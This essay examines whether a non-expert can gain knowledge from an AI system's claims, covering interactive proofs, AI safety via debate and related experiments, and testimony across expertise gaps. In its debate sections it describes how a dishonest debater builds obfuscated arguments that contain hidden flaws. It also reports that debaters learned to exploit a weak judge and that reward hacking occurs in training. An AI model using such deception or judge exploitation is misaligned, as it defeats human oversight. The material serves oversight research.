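Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that an efficient verifier can use an interactive proof to check the answer to any problem in the class PSPACE. This class contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them takes an extremely long time. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that these methods apply only to tasks with mathematically precise definitions. Shamir's theorem can fail when a computation has to consult a "black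 box", which gives answers without showing how it reaches them. Human judgement is a black box in this sense, and overseers mostly need help with questions that depend on it.

The manager's claim has an exact definition, but cryptographers can usually prove security only by assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Much of their confidence in these assumptions comes from years of failed attacks, and no known interactive proof would let her do without that evidence.

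### Whether a convinced verifier knows

After 20 correct answers, the verifier is almost certain that the graphs are different. Philosophers have used tests for prime numbers to discuss whether this kind of near-certainty amounts to knowledge. *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics* (2020) describes the Miller–Rabin test, in which a computer picks numbers at random and uses each to look for evidence that a large number n is composite (not prime). If it finds any, n is certainly composite. If it finds none after k picks, it declares n prime, and a composite number has a chance of less than 1/4ᵏ of being declared prime this way. Ten picks therefore give the same bound on error as 20 rounds with the graphs.

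Mathematicians use such tests but don't accept them as proofs. Fallis, in *more on probabilistic proofs*, is inclined to think they have no good epistemic reason for refusing, and that results established this way ought to appear in the *Annals of Mathematics*. After all, mathematicians accept long, complicated proofs that could easily contain a mistake.

Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, defends mathematicians' rejection of probabilistic proofs. An ordinary proof is transferable because an expert can become convinced by reading it, without trusting its author. Someone who reads that ten random numbers revealed nothing about n has to trust that the numbers were random, since the writer might have picked ten he knew to be uninformative. Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replies that randomized arguments are also transferable on any suitable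 definition. In *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, Fallis accepts that the goals of the mathematical community matter, but denies that transferability explains why the community completely rejects probabilistic proofs.

Transferability matters more to a company than to the verifier. She knows that she kept the coin tosses secret, but a transcript of the test proves nothing to her board, because anyone who knew the tosses could have written 20 correct answers. The board has to take her word for how she ran the test or run it again.

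A different objection also applies to the verifier. *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* (2022) compares probabilistic proofs to lotteries. If someone can know a theorem from a probabilistic proof alone, it seems that someone with a lottery ticket can know after all that it will lose.

But the verifier's position is closer to that of the newspaper reader. The ticket-holder would have had the same evidence if her ticket had won, whereas if the graphs had been the same, the prover would almost certainly have given a wrong answer and the verifier would have rejected the claim. A critic can still object that if the verifier knows the graphs differ, she can infer that she hasn't just witnessed 20 lucky guesses, which she could seemingly know only from the odds. But the newspaper reader can likewise infer that her paper hasn't misprinted the result. Anyone who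 accepts that the reader knows who won should therefore accept that the verifier knows the graphs differ, even though the verifier may have no idea where they differ.

### Setting two systems against each other

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second prover for questions that involve human judgement. Two AI systems see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

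Irving and his co-authors illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, and the judge prefers Bali because it is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They follow one line of argument to a point the judge can decide, without listing everything that matters about the two places. If both play as well as possible, the winner of that line should be the one with the better answer.

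A mathematical case shows how much work this can save. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can check whether a single number is prime but can't count them all. Bob asks Alice how many primes lie in each half of the range. Because her total is wrong, at least one of those figures must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to divide that half in the same way. After 20 divisions they are arguing about one number, which the judge can check.

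Irving and colleagues prove that, for any problem in PSPACE, an efficient judge can get the right answer from a debate played optimally. A judge who could only check a single proposed solution would be limited to NP, which researchers believe is much smaller. Interactive proofs with one prover can also solve every problem in PSPACE, and no others, but competition between provers can still work when the judge's decisions come from a black box.

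The theorem assumes that both sides play perfectly, however much computation this takes, and that the judge is right about the small question at the end. The evidence the debaters reveal must also be genuine. Nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. Training must also produce systems that play this way. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and say that their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, has to be tested for each setting.

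One system might argue that the manager's protocol is secure, and another that it is flawed because the tag doesn't cover the initialisation vector. The engineer could settle that dispute by testing one altered message. But if the second system had the same blind spot as the first, it wouldn't raise the objection.

### Flaws that neither side can locate

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and found that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can find. They call this problem obfuscated arguments.

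For example, some encryption systems rely on a number that is the product of two very large secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is composite, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime and offers two subclaims, that it has no factor below a certain size and that it has none above it. Bob knows that at least one subclaim is false, but he can't tell which. If he could always tell, he could break the encryption by repeatedly dividing the range until he found a factor. If he guesses and challenges a true subclaim, Alice can defend it honestly and win.

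Barnes and Christiano accept that the judge might learn to distrust arguments of this form, but they found less obvious versions in debates about physics problems. In their recipe, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that supports her answer and sounds like something an honest debater would say. The subclaim should probably be true if her answer is right, and have about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She repeats this many times, until she is either defending something true or has enough false assumptions to support her answer.

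A judge who rejected every argument whose flaws are hard to find would also reject some honest arguments, because those too can be long and depend on every step. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments, and one already had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written. The debaters' largest disagreement over any final claim in it was between about 100 per cent and 96 per cent confidence. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable to ask. Spot checks don't help much either, because if one step in 500 is false, checking ten at random will find it only 2 per cent of the time.

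### Two ways to limit obfuscation

Doubly-efficient debate, proposed by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, deals with the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a human could check. Bob reads it all and points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can no longer simply claim that a huge range contains no factors, because she would have to write out a check of every candidate.

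The protocol also allows cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent that can't see the rest of the debate, so the opponent can't change its answers to fit what has been said. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side can win with only slightly more computation than working through the argument takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements needed does not grow with the length of the argument.

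The result also extends to judgements on which people disagree. Suppose a system reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes one as flawed. Alice predicts that three quarters of human raters would call it flawed. If Bob objects, raters look at that one study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to her prediction. This version works only if small shifts in such probabilities don't affect the final answer too much. The number of judgements needed can be large even though it does not grow. In the protocol as the paper sets it out, a single disputed step would take something like 20 million judgements in a favourable case. The authors chose the constants to make the proof work, and their computer-checked version uses different ones.

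The bigger restriction is that the systems must be able to produce a complete argument that people could check with enough time and effort. The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the humans are wrong about some of the steps.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate meant to avoid writing everything out. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one and only has to say how probable each subclaim is. Alice then picks one, says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low, and divides it further. She gains if she is right about his error. In the last round, human judgement decides.

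Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims. Exactly one is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true and adds that they aren't all true. Alice can't estimate any subclaim's chance better than Bob can, so whichever one she picks, she gains almost nothing on average. In the older kind of debate, Bob would have had to guess which subclaim was false, and would usually have been wrong.

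The paper proves two main results, and they need different assumptions.

- An honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover's expected reward low, even if her argument is obfuscated. He needs more computing power than she does, by an amount that grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per round, so she can offer only a few at a time. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists. It builds him with a method that nobody could run in practice, because each step would require knowing the right answers.
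- An honest prover can win if she knows the answers to all her subclaims and her argument is stable. Stability means that if each answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, for some modest number ρ. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the current one corrects this.

A conclusion that a drug works might be stable. If two thirds of studies support it, serious faults in a few won't change the majority result, and in this example ρ is 4. But in an argument that needs all ten of its steps, ρ is 10. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ raised to a power one greater than the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, that is 1/256 for the drug and 1/10,000 for the ten-step argument. The protocol therefore guarantees little reward for delicate arguments,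 even correct ones, and security proofs are usually delicate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts and use debate for the rest.

### What happens with real judges

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that when Michael and colleagues set up this comparison in 2023, they assigned the adviser the right answer half the time. A judge who always agreed with the adviser would be right half the time. The same article recounts a 2024 finding that judges agree more often with stronger advisers and become less accurate as a result.

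The early results on debate, reviewed in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), depended heavily on what the judge could see. In 2022, short debates did not improve people's answers to difficult reading questions. Michael and colleagues then let the debaters see a text that was hidden from the judge, and found that debate did better than consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) used a similar set-up with language models as debaters. Debate helped weaker judges, especially when the researchers optimised the debaters for persuasiveness. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used language models as judges on a wider range of tasks. When no text was hidden, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

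Two later studies tested human judges on factual claims. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for several experiments on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each participant saw only one debate, and about half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic.

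| Judges | Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views | Single adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical views | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, all judges | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, all judges | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

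In both studies debate made people more accurate, while in these comparisons a single adviser made them less accurate or left them about the same. The improvement in Carro and colleagues' study is statistically significant, but accuracy started below chance. Their percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, and with so few, a final score of 57.6 per cent is hard to distinguish from the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Some of the gain could have come from people who gave up a false belief without becoming good judges of the arguments. Pooling the judges' votes, with more weight for confident ones, raised the accuracy of the group decision from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards brought no further improvement.

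The results for AI judges were less encouraging. When Carro and colleagues gave the models no false beliefs to start with, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. In panels of copies of one model, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The pattern reversed in more varied panels.

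Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap between debater and judge is neither very small nor very large, though they didn't vary the gap directly. They also cite work by Elasky and colleagues, which found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but every method worked less well as the overseen system became stronger.

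These findings concern judges of debates, but researchers ultimately want to use debate to train systems, and they have made some early progress. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a system earns a high score without doing the task properly. In another 2026 study, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

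Comparing debate with a single consultant can overstate its value to the manager, because the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. A system that honestly gives its best answer and is right 95 per cent of the time is a much better source. If the manager's own verdicts on debates were right only 58 per cent of the time, she would do far better to accept that system's answer. Debate is worth having when she doesn't know how reliable the system is, or suspects that it would mislead her.

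### Missing information and missing concepts

In the hidden-text experiments, the judge could have understood the information she lacked, and a debater could supply it by quoting the right sentence. The experiment in Irving and colleagues' original paper had the same structure, but the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels that the debaters chose to reveal. With six pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

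The manager, by contrast, has a conceptual gap. She could read all of the protocol's documentation and still be unable to judge whether the protocol is secure, because she lacks the concepts she needs to recognize which details matter. A judge can close an information gap by receiving a fact she can already understand, but to close a conceptual gap she has to learn to think about the subject in a new way, which may take months or years.

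Barnes and Christiano explain that this is hard for debate because experts can often be justifiably confident of an answer without being able to write a reasonably short argument for it that a layperson could check at every step. Experts can make a much shorter argument using their own concepts, but they may trust those concepts because of long experience rather than because they could derive them from anything simpler. In lay terms, the argument may be so long that the expert can no longer find the mistakes in it. Debate is better suited to what a system knows through step-by-step reasoning than to what it has learned by finding patterns in data.

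Carro and colleagues hid no text, which brings their experiment closer to the manager's case, but its statements were still easy to understand. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only explored the possibility of one. A person who knows nothing about this can still understand both answers. Carro and colleagues describe the task as structurally simple, and no outside experts verified the statements.

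To test whether judges had learned anything more general, some were asked a question about a different part of the same topic after the debate. Of these, 58.4 per cent were right, compared with 50.6 per cent before, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An experiment aimed at the conceptual gap would give judges all the material in a field that takes years to learn, such as cryptography, and let two experts or AI systems debate. It would then measure how accurate the judges' verdicts were and how well the judges could apply them to new cases. None of the experiments described here did this with AI debaters. The closest are Barnes and Christiano's physics debates between people, where obfuscated arguments appeared.

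### Whether a good judge knows in the single case

If a better version of debate makes the manager right 80 per cent of the time, she could still know the answer in some debates, even though few people would say that someone knows a football result from a newspaper that misprints one in five. For example, she might follow a decisive point in 60 per cent of debates and always be right about those, and guess in the other 40 per cent, getting half of those right. She could know the answers in the first group, provided she isn't just as convinced by the debates in which she is guessing.

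Confidence helps her tell these cases apart to some extent. In Carro and colleagues' debate and deliberation experiments, 61.3 per cent of the human judgements made after the debate were right. Among those made with at least 85 per cent confidence, 75 per cent were right, but these were only 27.6 per cent of all the judgements.

The manager also can't become more certain by repeating the debate, the way she could with the graph protocol. There, a cheating prover's lucky guesses are independent because each round uses a new coin toss. In a debate, she can fall for the same persuasive mistake every time. When Carro and colleagues enlarged their panels from three AI judges to seven, final accuracy didn't reliably improve.

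Whether the engineer's warrant comes from the arguments or the procedure depends partly on who wins the debate. If the opponent says that the tag doesn't cover the initialisation vector, and the engineer confirms it, she knows that step 4 of the explanation fails. It no longer matters why the opponent raised the objection or whether debates are reliable in general.

When the claim survives, however, she has only seen one line of attack fail. To conclude that the protocol is secure, she has to assume that the opponent would have found any flaw and been able to show it to her. Suppose she starts with even odds that the protocol is secure, the opponent exposes 90 per cent of flawed protocols, and it never persuades her that a secure one is flawed. A protocol that survives then has about a 91 per cent chance of being secure. If obfuscation means the opponent exposes only 10 per cent of flawed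 protocols, that chance is only about 53 per cent, although she may have heard exactly the same debate.

Some researchers hope for more. In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman hopes that the answers people rely on will ultimately be based on cases in which a human "fully understood why that answer is correct", with little deference to the system. A judge can realistically reach that understanding when she can see a flaw in a claim, but it is harder when the claim survives the debate, because a debate stays short by showing her only one of a great many lines of argument.

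In practice, the manager might not see a debate at all. Irving and colleagues propose that after training, the system need only state its answer. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) says that to rely on such a system, a company would have to show that the system has become good at the debate game, that this skill implies it is mostly honest, that it won't become significantly less honest in use, and that the setting tolerates some errors. None of these claims is about the manager's protocol, and she couldn't verify any of them by reading the answer. Even the theorem about prover-estimator debate guarantees only that training rewards correct answers on average. If she has good reason to believe the answer, that reason comes from the training procedure, and she would have to trust the people who tested it.

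## Whether speaker and hearer share a proposition across an expertise gap

The manager may come to believe something other than what the system asserted, even if the system is right about her protocol, she is entitled to trust it, and its claim has survived a good debate. Peet's *Knowledge-Yielding Communication* (2019) gives a simple example. Mary tells Petra that Tom is in town, but Petra mishears and comes to believe that Tom is a clown. Petra doesn't know that Tom is a clown, even if he happens to be one and Mary is honest and well informed.

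The manager has heard every word correctly. Her difficulty is that she may not know what some of them mean.

### The content preservation model

Most theories of testimony assume that if a speaker asserts that p, the hearer must come to believe p itself. Elizabeth Fricker writes that the proposition the speaker presents as true "must be identical with the one grasped by her audience". In *Testimonial knowledge and content preservation*, Pollock (2023) calls this assumption the content preservation model and notes that few epistemologists have argued for it.

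Common accounts of testimony rely on the speaker and hearer sharing a proposition. On the transmission view, a speaker passes on her knowledge of p, and it is hard to see how a hearer could receive that knowledge by believing something else. On the assurance view, the speaker takes responsibility for p, so if the hearer believes q instead, no one has taken responsibility for q. Many epistemologists also picture testimony as a chain that leads back to someone with evidence of her own. If the claim changes along the way, that evidence may not support what people at the end of the chain believe.

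Sanford Goldberg does argue for the model in *Anti-Individualism* (2007), where he sets three conditions on testimonial knowledge: the speaker would have offered the testimony only if it was true, the hearer has a reliable way of working out which proposition the speaker put forward, and she can reliably tell good testimony from bad. He thinks she has to recover the speaker's own proposition because of what it means to rely on someone's word. If the system says p and the manager believes q, she isn't relying on the system to have got q right, because it never put q forward. At best she hopes that q is true because it resembles p. She couldn't properly refer someone who challenged her about q to the system, or blame the system if q turned out to be false.

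A hearer who reaches the right proposition by luck doesn't learn it from the speaker. Peet discusses an example of Brian Loar's in which Smith and Jones have been talking about a man they see on the train every morning. Smith then says "He is a stockbroker" about a man on television, and Jones thinks he means the man on the train. Neither realises that the two are the same man. Jones forms a true belief about the right person, but he hasn't learned it from Smith. The manager would be in Jones's position if the system meant the design she uploaded today, she thought it meant last month's version, and the two happened to be identical.

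Yet people seem to recover the right proposition all the time, even from strangers who give them directions. Goldberg thinks a hearer does this by taking the speaker's words to mean what the hearer would mean by them, adjusting for words like "I" and "here". He argues that this can be reliable only if public norms determine what the words mean. Begby, in *Lexical Norms, Language Comprehension, and the Epistemology of Testimony*, objects that a norm can exist no matter how many speakers ignore it. Hearers can rely on a norm only if speakers have absorbed it, and in his view speakers absorb it through the same social pressures that would make people speak alike anyway.

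Begby's objection matters for the manager because the standard definition of "adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack" doesn't show that the system uses the phrase in the standard way, or that she understands it that way. Cryptographers could test the system's usage by asking it to classify attacks they already understand, but someone would also have to test the manager's understanding.

### Using a word on other people's terms

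The manager may be able to believe the system's proposition without knowing the definition, since people often seem to have thoughts about things they can't define or recognise. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech and that his ideas of the two were the same. Yet when he said "elm" he meant elms. He explained this by a division of linguistic labour, in which some speakers can tell the trees apart and everyone else uses "elm" to mean the trees those speakers would identify as elms. Using a word to mean whatever experts mean by it is called deference. If a forester had told Putnam that the tree outside his window was an elm, he would have learned that it was an elm, not just that it was an elm or a beech.

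Tyler Burge extended the point from words to beliefs in "Individualism and the Mental" (1979). He describes a patient who has many true beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it in his wrists and fingers for years. The patient tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so nobody can have it in the thigh, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge holds that the patient had a false belief about arthritis, not a true belief about some condition that he alone called "arthritis".

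Burge then imagines the same patient, with the same bodily history and feelings, in a community where doctors use "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, including some in the thigh. There the patient's words express a different belief, which could be true. Nothing inside the patient has changed, so what he believes must depend partly on how other people use the word.

If Putnam and Burge are right, the manager can believe the system's proposition without being able to define its terms. She uses "adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack" to mean whatever cryptographers mean by it. She might mistakenly think that such attacks involve stealing keys and still have a belief about them, as the patient has a belief about arthritis. She can defer to human experts because they defined the phrase and can correct her. If a system used a concept that no human had, she would have no such experts to defer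 to.

Goldberg thinks deference arises from our dependence on testimony, because we take over other people's concepts as we learn from what they tell us. This explains why deference is so common, but it doesn't establish how little a person can understand and still count as having learned something.

### How little competence is enough

Deference to experts has limits. Burge says that if someone thought "orangutan" was the name of a fruit drink, we would be reluctant to say that he believed he had been drinking orangutans for breakfast. Putnam likewise held that speakers must know something about typical elms to count as having the word "elm". A manager who thought that an adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack was a kind of lawsuit would therefore not believe the proposition the system expressed when it told her about one, even if she could repeat its words perfectly.

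A manager who knows only that the term refers to some way of attacking encryption is harder to classify. She is in the same position as Hardwig when he hears about quarks. Unlike someone who has only been told that a line of Finnish is true, both can drop the quotation marks and repeat the claim in their own language. But if deferring to experts is enough for them to grasp the proposition, they could go from knowing that a sentence is true to knowing the proposition it expresses just by dropping the quotation marks, which seems too easy.

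One way to resist this is to deny that they have the proposition in mind, because repeating words isn't the same as thinking the thought. Another is to accept that they have it in mind but deny that their belief is well enough grounded to be knowledge. Pollock (2021) takes the second approach in *Linguistic Understanding and Testimonial Warrant*. She criticises what she calls the Liberal View, that a hearer's poor understanding doesn't matter as long as she grasps the content the speaker expressed. Pollock argues that someone who understands a claim poorly is less able to recognise evidence for or against it, and that in many such cases her belief lacks the warrant that knowledge requires. If so, people acquire much less knowledge from testimony than the Liberal View implies.

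The second approach makes it easier to say how much competence the manager needs, because we can find out which evidence she would recognise. Philosophers disagree about exactly when a person has a concept.

She should also be able to tell when the system says something different. Suppose it had told her that the protocol is secure against *chosen-plaintext* attack, a weaker guarantee that covers an attacker who can have texts of his choice encrypted but can't get anything decrypted. If she would still have concluded that hackers can't trick the server into giving away messages, then she has no reliable way of recovering what the system says. If the protocol had met only the weaker standard, her conclusion might well have been wrong.

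### Milk in the fridge

The manager's trouble with technical words is only part of the problem, because people can misunderstand each other even when they know all the words. Pollock's main example is "There is milk in the fridge." Taken strictly, this is true if a trace of dried milk is stuck to the ceiling of the fridge, or if someone has mixed the milk with ketchup. Some philosophers of language call this strict meaning the sentence's minimal content, which depends almost entirely on the words rather than the situation. But a speaker who says the sentence to someone making coffee means roughly that the fridge has enough drinkable milk for a cup of coffee.

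Pollock argues that the content preservation model faces a dilemma, whichever kind of content testimony has.

- If testimony has minimal content, hearers can usually recover it but seldom learn much from it. Anyone who keeps milk probably knows already that there is a trace of it somewhere in the fridge. Some minimal contents are also plainly false, so nobody can know them. "Every beer is in the bucket", taken strictly, means every beer in the universe.
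- If testimony has rich content, it is informative, but hearers seldom recover it exactly. They have to fill in what the words leave out, and they do so from their own assumptions, which differ from the speaker's. Suppose the speaker thinks milk is fine for ten days in the fridge, and the hearer thinks three. If the milk is five days old, the speaker has said something true and the hearer has come to believe something false.

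A compromise that might avoid both problems is to say that what a speaker says depends on the question under discussion. If someone asks which material is strong enough for a space shuttle that must carry 35 tons, endure extreme temperatures and survive severe dust storms, the answer "Steel is strong enough" means strong enough for all that. Pollock replies that this still leaves open whether the steel will survive for ten seconds or many years, and whether it has to be three kilometres thick. The speaker and hearer both take these things as settled. If we add them to what the speaker said, the hearer is again unlikely to recover exactly the same content.

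Speakers could reduce the problem by being more explicit, but Pollock observes that they usually aren't, except perhaps in specialised settings such as law. Cryptography is surely another such setting. Its definitions specify what an attacker may do and what counts as success, so the dilemma is less serious when cryptographers talk to each other.

The problem remains serious for the manager. If the system tells her in plain words that attackers can't read her messages, she will supply the missing details herself. She may assume that the claim covers thieves with stolen keys, or that it will hold for thirty years, when the system meant only that it will hold until someone builds a large quantum computer. If the system uses the technical phrase, the claim is more definite, but she may not understand it well enough to benefit.

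The manager may not notice that anything has gone wrong. Pollock cites work by Keysar and Henly suggesting that speakers often overestimate how well their audience understands them, and Drożdżowicz's argument that listeners routinely settle for a rough interpretation without realising it. People seldom ask each other to prove that they have understood, partly because it would be rude, but the manager doesn't have to worry about being rude to a machine. She could tell the system what she thinks its claim means, give an example of something it rules out, and ask for corrections. This would probably catch the mistake about stolen keys, although she could misunderstand the corrections too.

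The dilemma may show only that the model is too strict. Adler, in his review of *Anti-Individualism*, gives everyday cases in which people mean slightly different things and still communicate. You might count older teenagers as adults when I don't, or we might disagree about whether a dinner party that "starts at six" allows for 5 or 20 minutes' delay. He thinks our understandings are close enough for most practical purposes. If every such difference produces a new proposition, people will rarely share one. Pollock herself concludes that epistemologists should look seriously at alternatives to content preservation, not that testimonial knowledge is rare.

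### Borrowed content

Defenders of the model can try one more way to guarantee that the content stays the same. The hearer could intend to mean whatever the speaker meant. The manager then wouldn't have to reconstruct the system's message from her own assumptions, so she couldn't reconstruct it wrongly. This goes further than ordinary deference, which gives her the public meaning of a word, because she also borrows whatever else the speaker had in mind.

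Pollock accepts that borrowing would preserve the content but objects that it would be useless to the hearer. The borrowed belief has no connections to the hearer's other beliefs, so the hearer can't tell what follows from it, what would count as evidence for it, or how to act on it.

This also makes the belief a poor candidate for knowledge. A hearer doesn't know something if she has an unanswered defeater for it, meaning a reason to doubt it that she can't answer. Someone with borrowed content has no such defeaters, but only because she couldn't recognize any information about the subject as a reason to doubt the claim. Her lack of defeaters is therefore no evidence that the claim is true.

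We can test this by comparing two versions of the manager. One only intends to mean whatever the system meant. The other roughly understands what an attacker can do, according to the claim, and what he still can't find out.

| What she hears | With borrowed content | With a rough grasp |
|---|---|---|
| A cryptographer says that the system's sentence is false. | She can see that this counts against the claim. | She can see that this counts against the claim. |
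| The server accepted a copy of a message with one byte altered. | She can't tell whether this matters. | She can see that an attacker might learn something by submitting such a copy. |
| A contractor has lost a laptop with a key on it. | She may think that the claim is now false. | She can see that the claim never covered stolen keys, although the company has to act. |
| A mathematician has found a fast way to solve a problem that the encryption relies on being hard. | She can't tell whether this matters. | She can't tell unless someone explains the connection. |

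Pollock's objection is strong in the second case, where the manager with borrowed content would ignore a serious warning. The lost laptop shows that she could also give up a true belief for a bad reason. But the first case shows that she can still respond to some counterevidence, such as reports about the system's reliability or about whether its sentence is true.

A defender of borrowed content could add that someone else can watch for the counterevidence the manager would miss. If the company's cryptographer follows the research and would warn her about any problem, her belief is sensitive to counterevidence through him, just as a small child's beliefs may be through the child's parents. This could help save her warrant, but it doesn't make the content more useful to her. Like someone who merely knows that the sentence is true, she can respond only to reports about the sentence and its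 source, so the two are in much the same position when deciding about the launch.

A rough grasp is a great improvement, and the manager can acquire it in perhaps ten minutes. It doesn't make her an expert, as the mathematician's discovery shows. But few people could say which discoveries in physiology would undermine their doctor's diagnosis, and we still say they know what is wrong with them. It would be unreasonable to require the manager to recognise every possible defeater, though she should at least recognise those that bear directly on what the claim allows and rules out.

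### Knowing a similar proposition

The rough version of the claim isn't exactly what the system asserted, since the technical definition is more precise. According to Peet, the manager can still gain knowledge despite this difference. In one of his examples, Branden tells Emily that Michael Jordan is tall. Branden uses "tall" to mean over 1.8 metres, and Emily uses it to mean over a very slightly lower height, so she believes a different proposition from the one he intended. But Jordan is 1.98 metres tall, so her belief could not easily have been false, and she seems to know it.

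The difference can also be larger. Sam and Marie have bought beer for a party, and some guests have brought their own. Sam comes back late and asks whether there is any beer left, meaning any at all. Marie thinks he is asking about the beer they bought, and says no. Sam concludes that there is no beer at the party, which is true. Molly, who is listening, knows that the guests' beer has gone too, and would have corrected Marie if any were left. Peet thinks that Sam knows there is no beer left, and that he wouldn't have known it without Molly there, even though he and Marie would each have had the same proposition in mind as they do with her there.

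Peet therefore requires that the two propositions are either both true or both false, and that this agreement is not the result of luck or a deviant process. The propositions don't have to be similar, but they usually are when these conditions are met, because unrelated propositions rarely agree in truth value except by luck.

Pollock defends an alternative closer to the traditional view. The hearer's content may differ from the speaker's as long as both represent the same state of affairs. "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" may express different thoughts, but both are about Venus, so if one is true the other must be too. She thinks that people with different ideas of a thing can still represent the same thing, because most of us defer to experts and take a word to stand for whatever they use it for.

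Peet's condition separates two beliefs the manager might form. She might believe that an attacker who gets the server to decrypt other messages still can't read the one he wants. This follows from what the system said. Or she might believe that no outsider will ever read the company's messages. This doesn't follow, because someone could steal a key. Even if the second belief turns out to be true, that is partly luck. She may know the first, but the system's word doesn't give her knowledge of the second.

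Someone can believe a mathematical truth, which could not have been false, without knowing it. Peet imagines Ben, whose broken calculator displays random numbers but happens to give the right answer, 10,813, for 1867 + 8946. Ben clearly doesn't know the sum, because his way of forming beliefs could easily have given him a false one about a similar question. Whether a design meets the cryptographic definition is also a mathematical question, so the manager's belief about it might be one that couldn't have been false. That isn't enough for knowledge if she would have formed the same belief after being told that the design was secure against chosen-plaintext attack.

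It is also debatable how much the manager has to know about what the system meant. Peet's *Testimonial Knowledge Without Knowledge of What is Said* describes Sally, who has a chip in her brain that sometimes makes her say "that is a fuel efficient car". It does this only near fuel-efficient cars, and only when she doesn't intend to say it. One day she says it deliberately to her friend Matt. He can't know that she meant it, because he could easily have heard the same words from the chip. Peet argues that Matt still learns that the car is fuel efficient, since he would not have heard those words if it weren't. By the same reasoning, the manager might learn something from the system without being able to know that it intended to say anything. But Sally did intend it, so the case doesn't show that a speaker needs no intentions at all.

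### What a looser requirement costs

If a similar proposition is good enough for knowledge, that knowledge becomes harder to pass on. Suppose the manager tells the board that attackers can't read messages by tricking the server. The board tells the sales team that attackers can't read messages, and the sales team tells customers that nobody can. Each version is similar to the one before, but the last is quite different from what the system said. If every retelling has a 5 per cent chance of turning a truth into a falsehood, a true claim has about a 77 per cent chance of staying true through five retellings.

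Pollock raises this difficulty for the suggestion that people share only the overlap between what the speaker asserts and what the hearer believes. The manager can't tell exactly which part of her belief overlaps with the system's claim, so she passes on the whole belief. The next person may recover a different part of it. In a long enough chain, only minimal content is certain to survive, and it is seldom informative.

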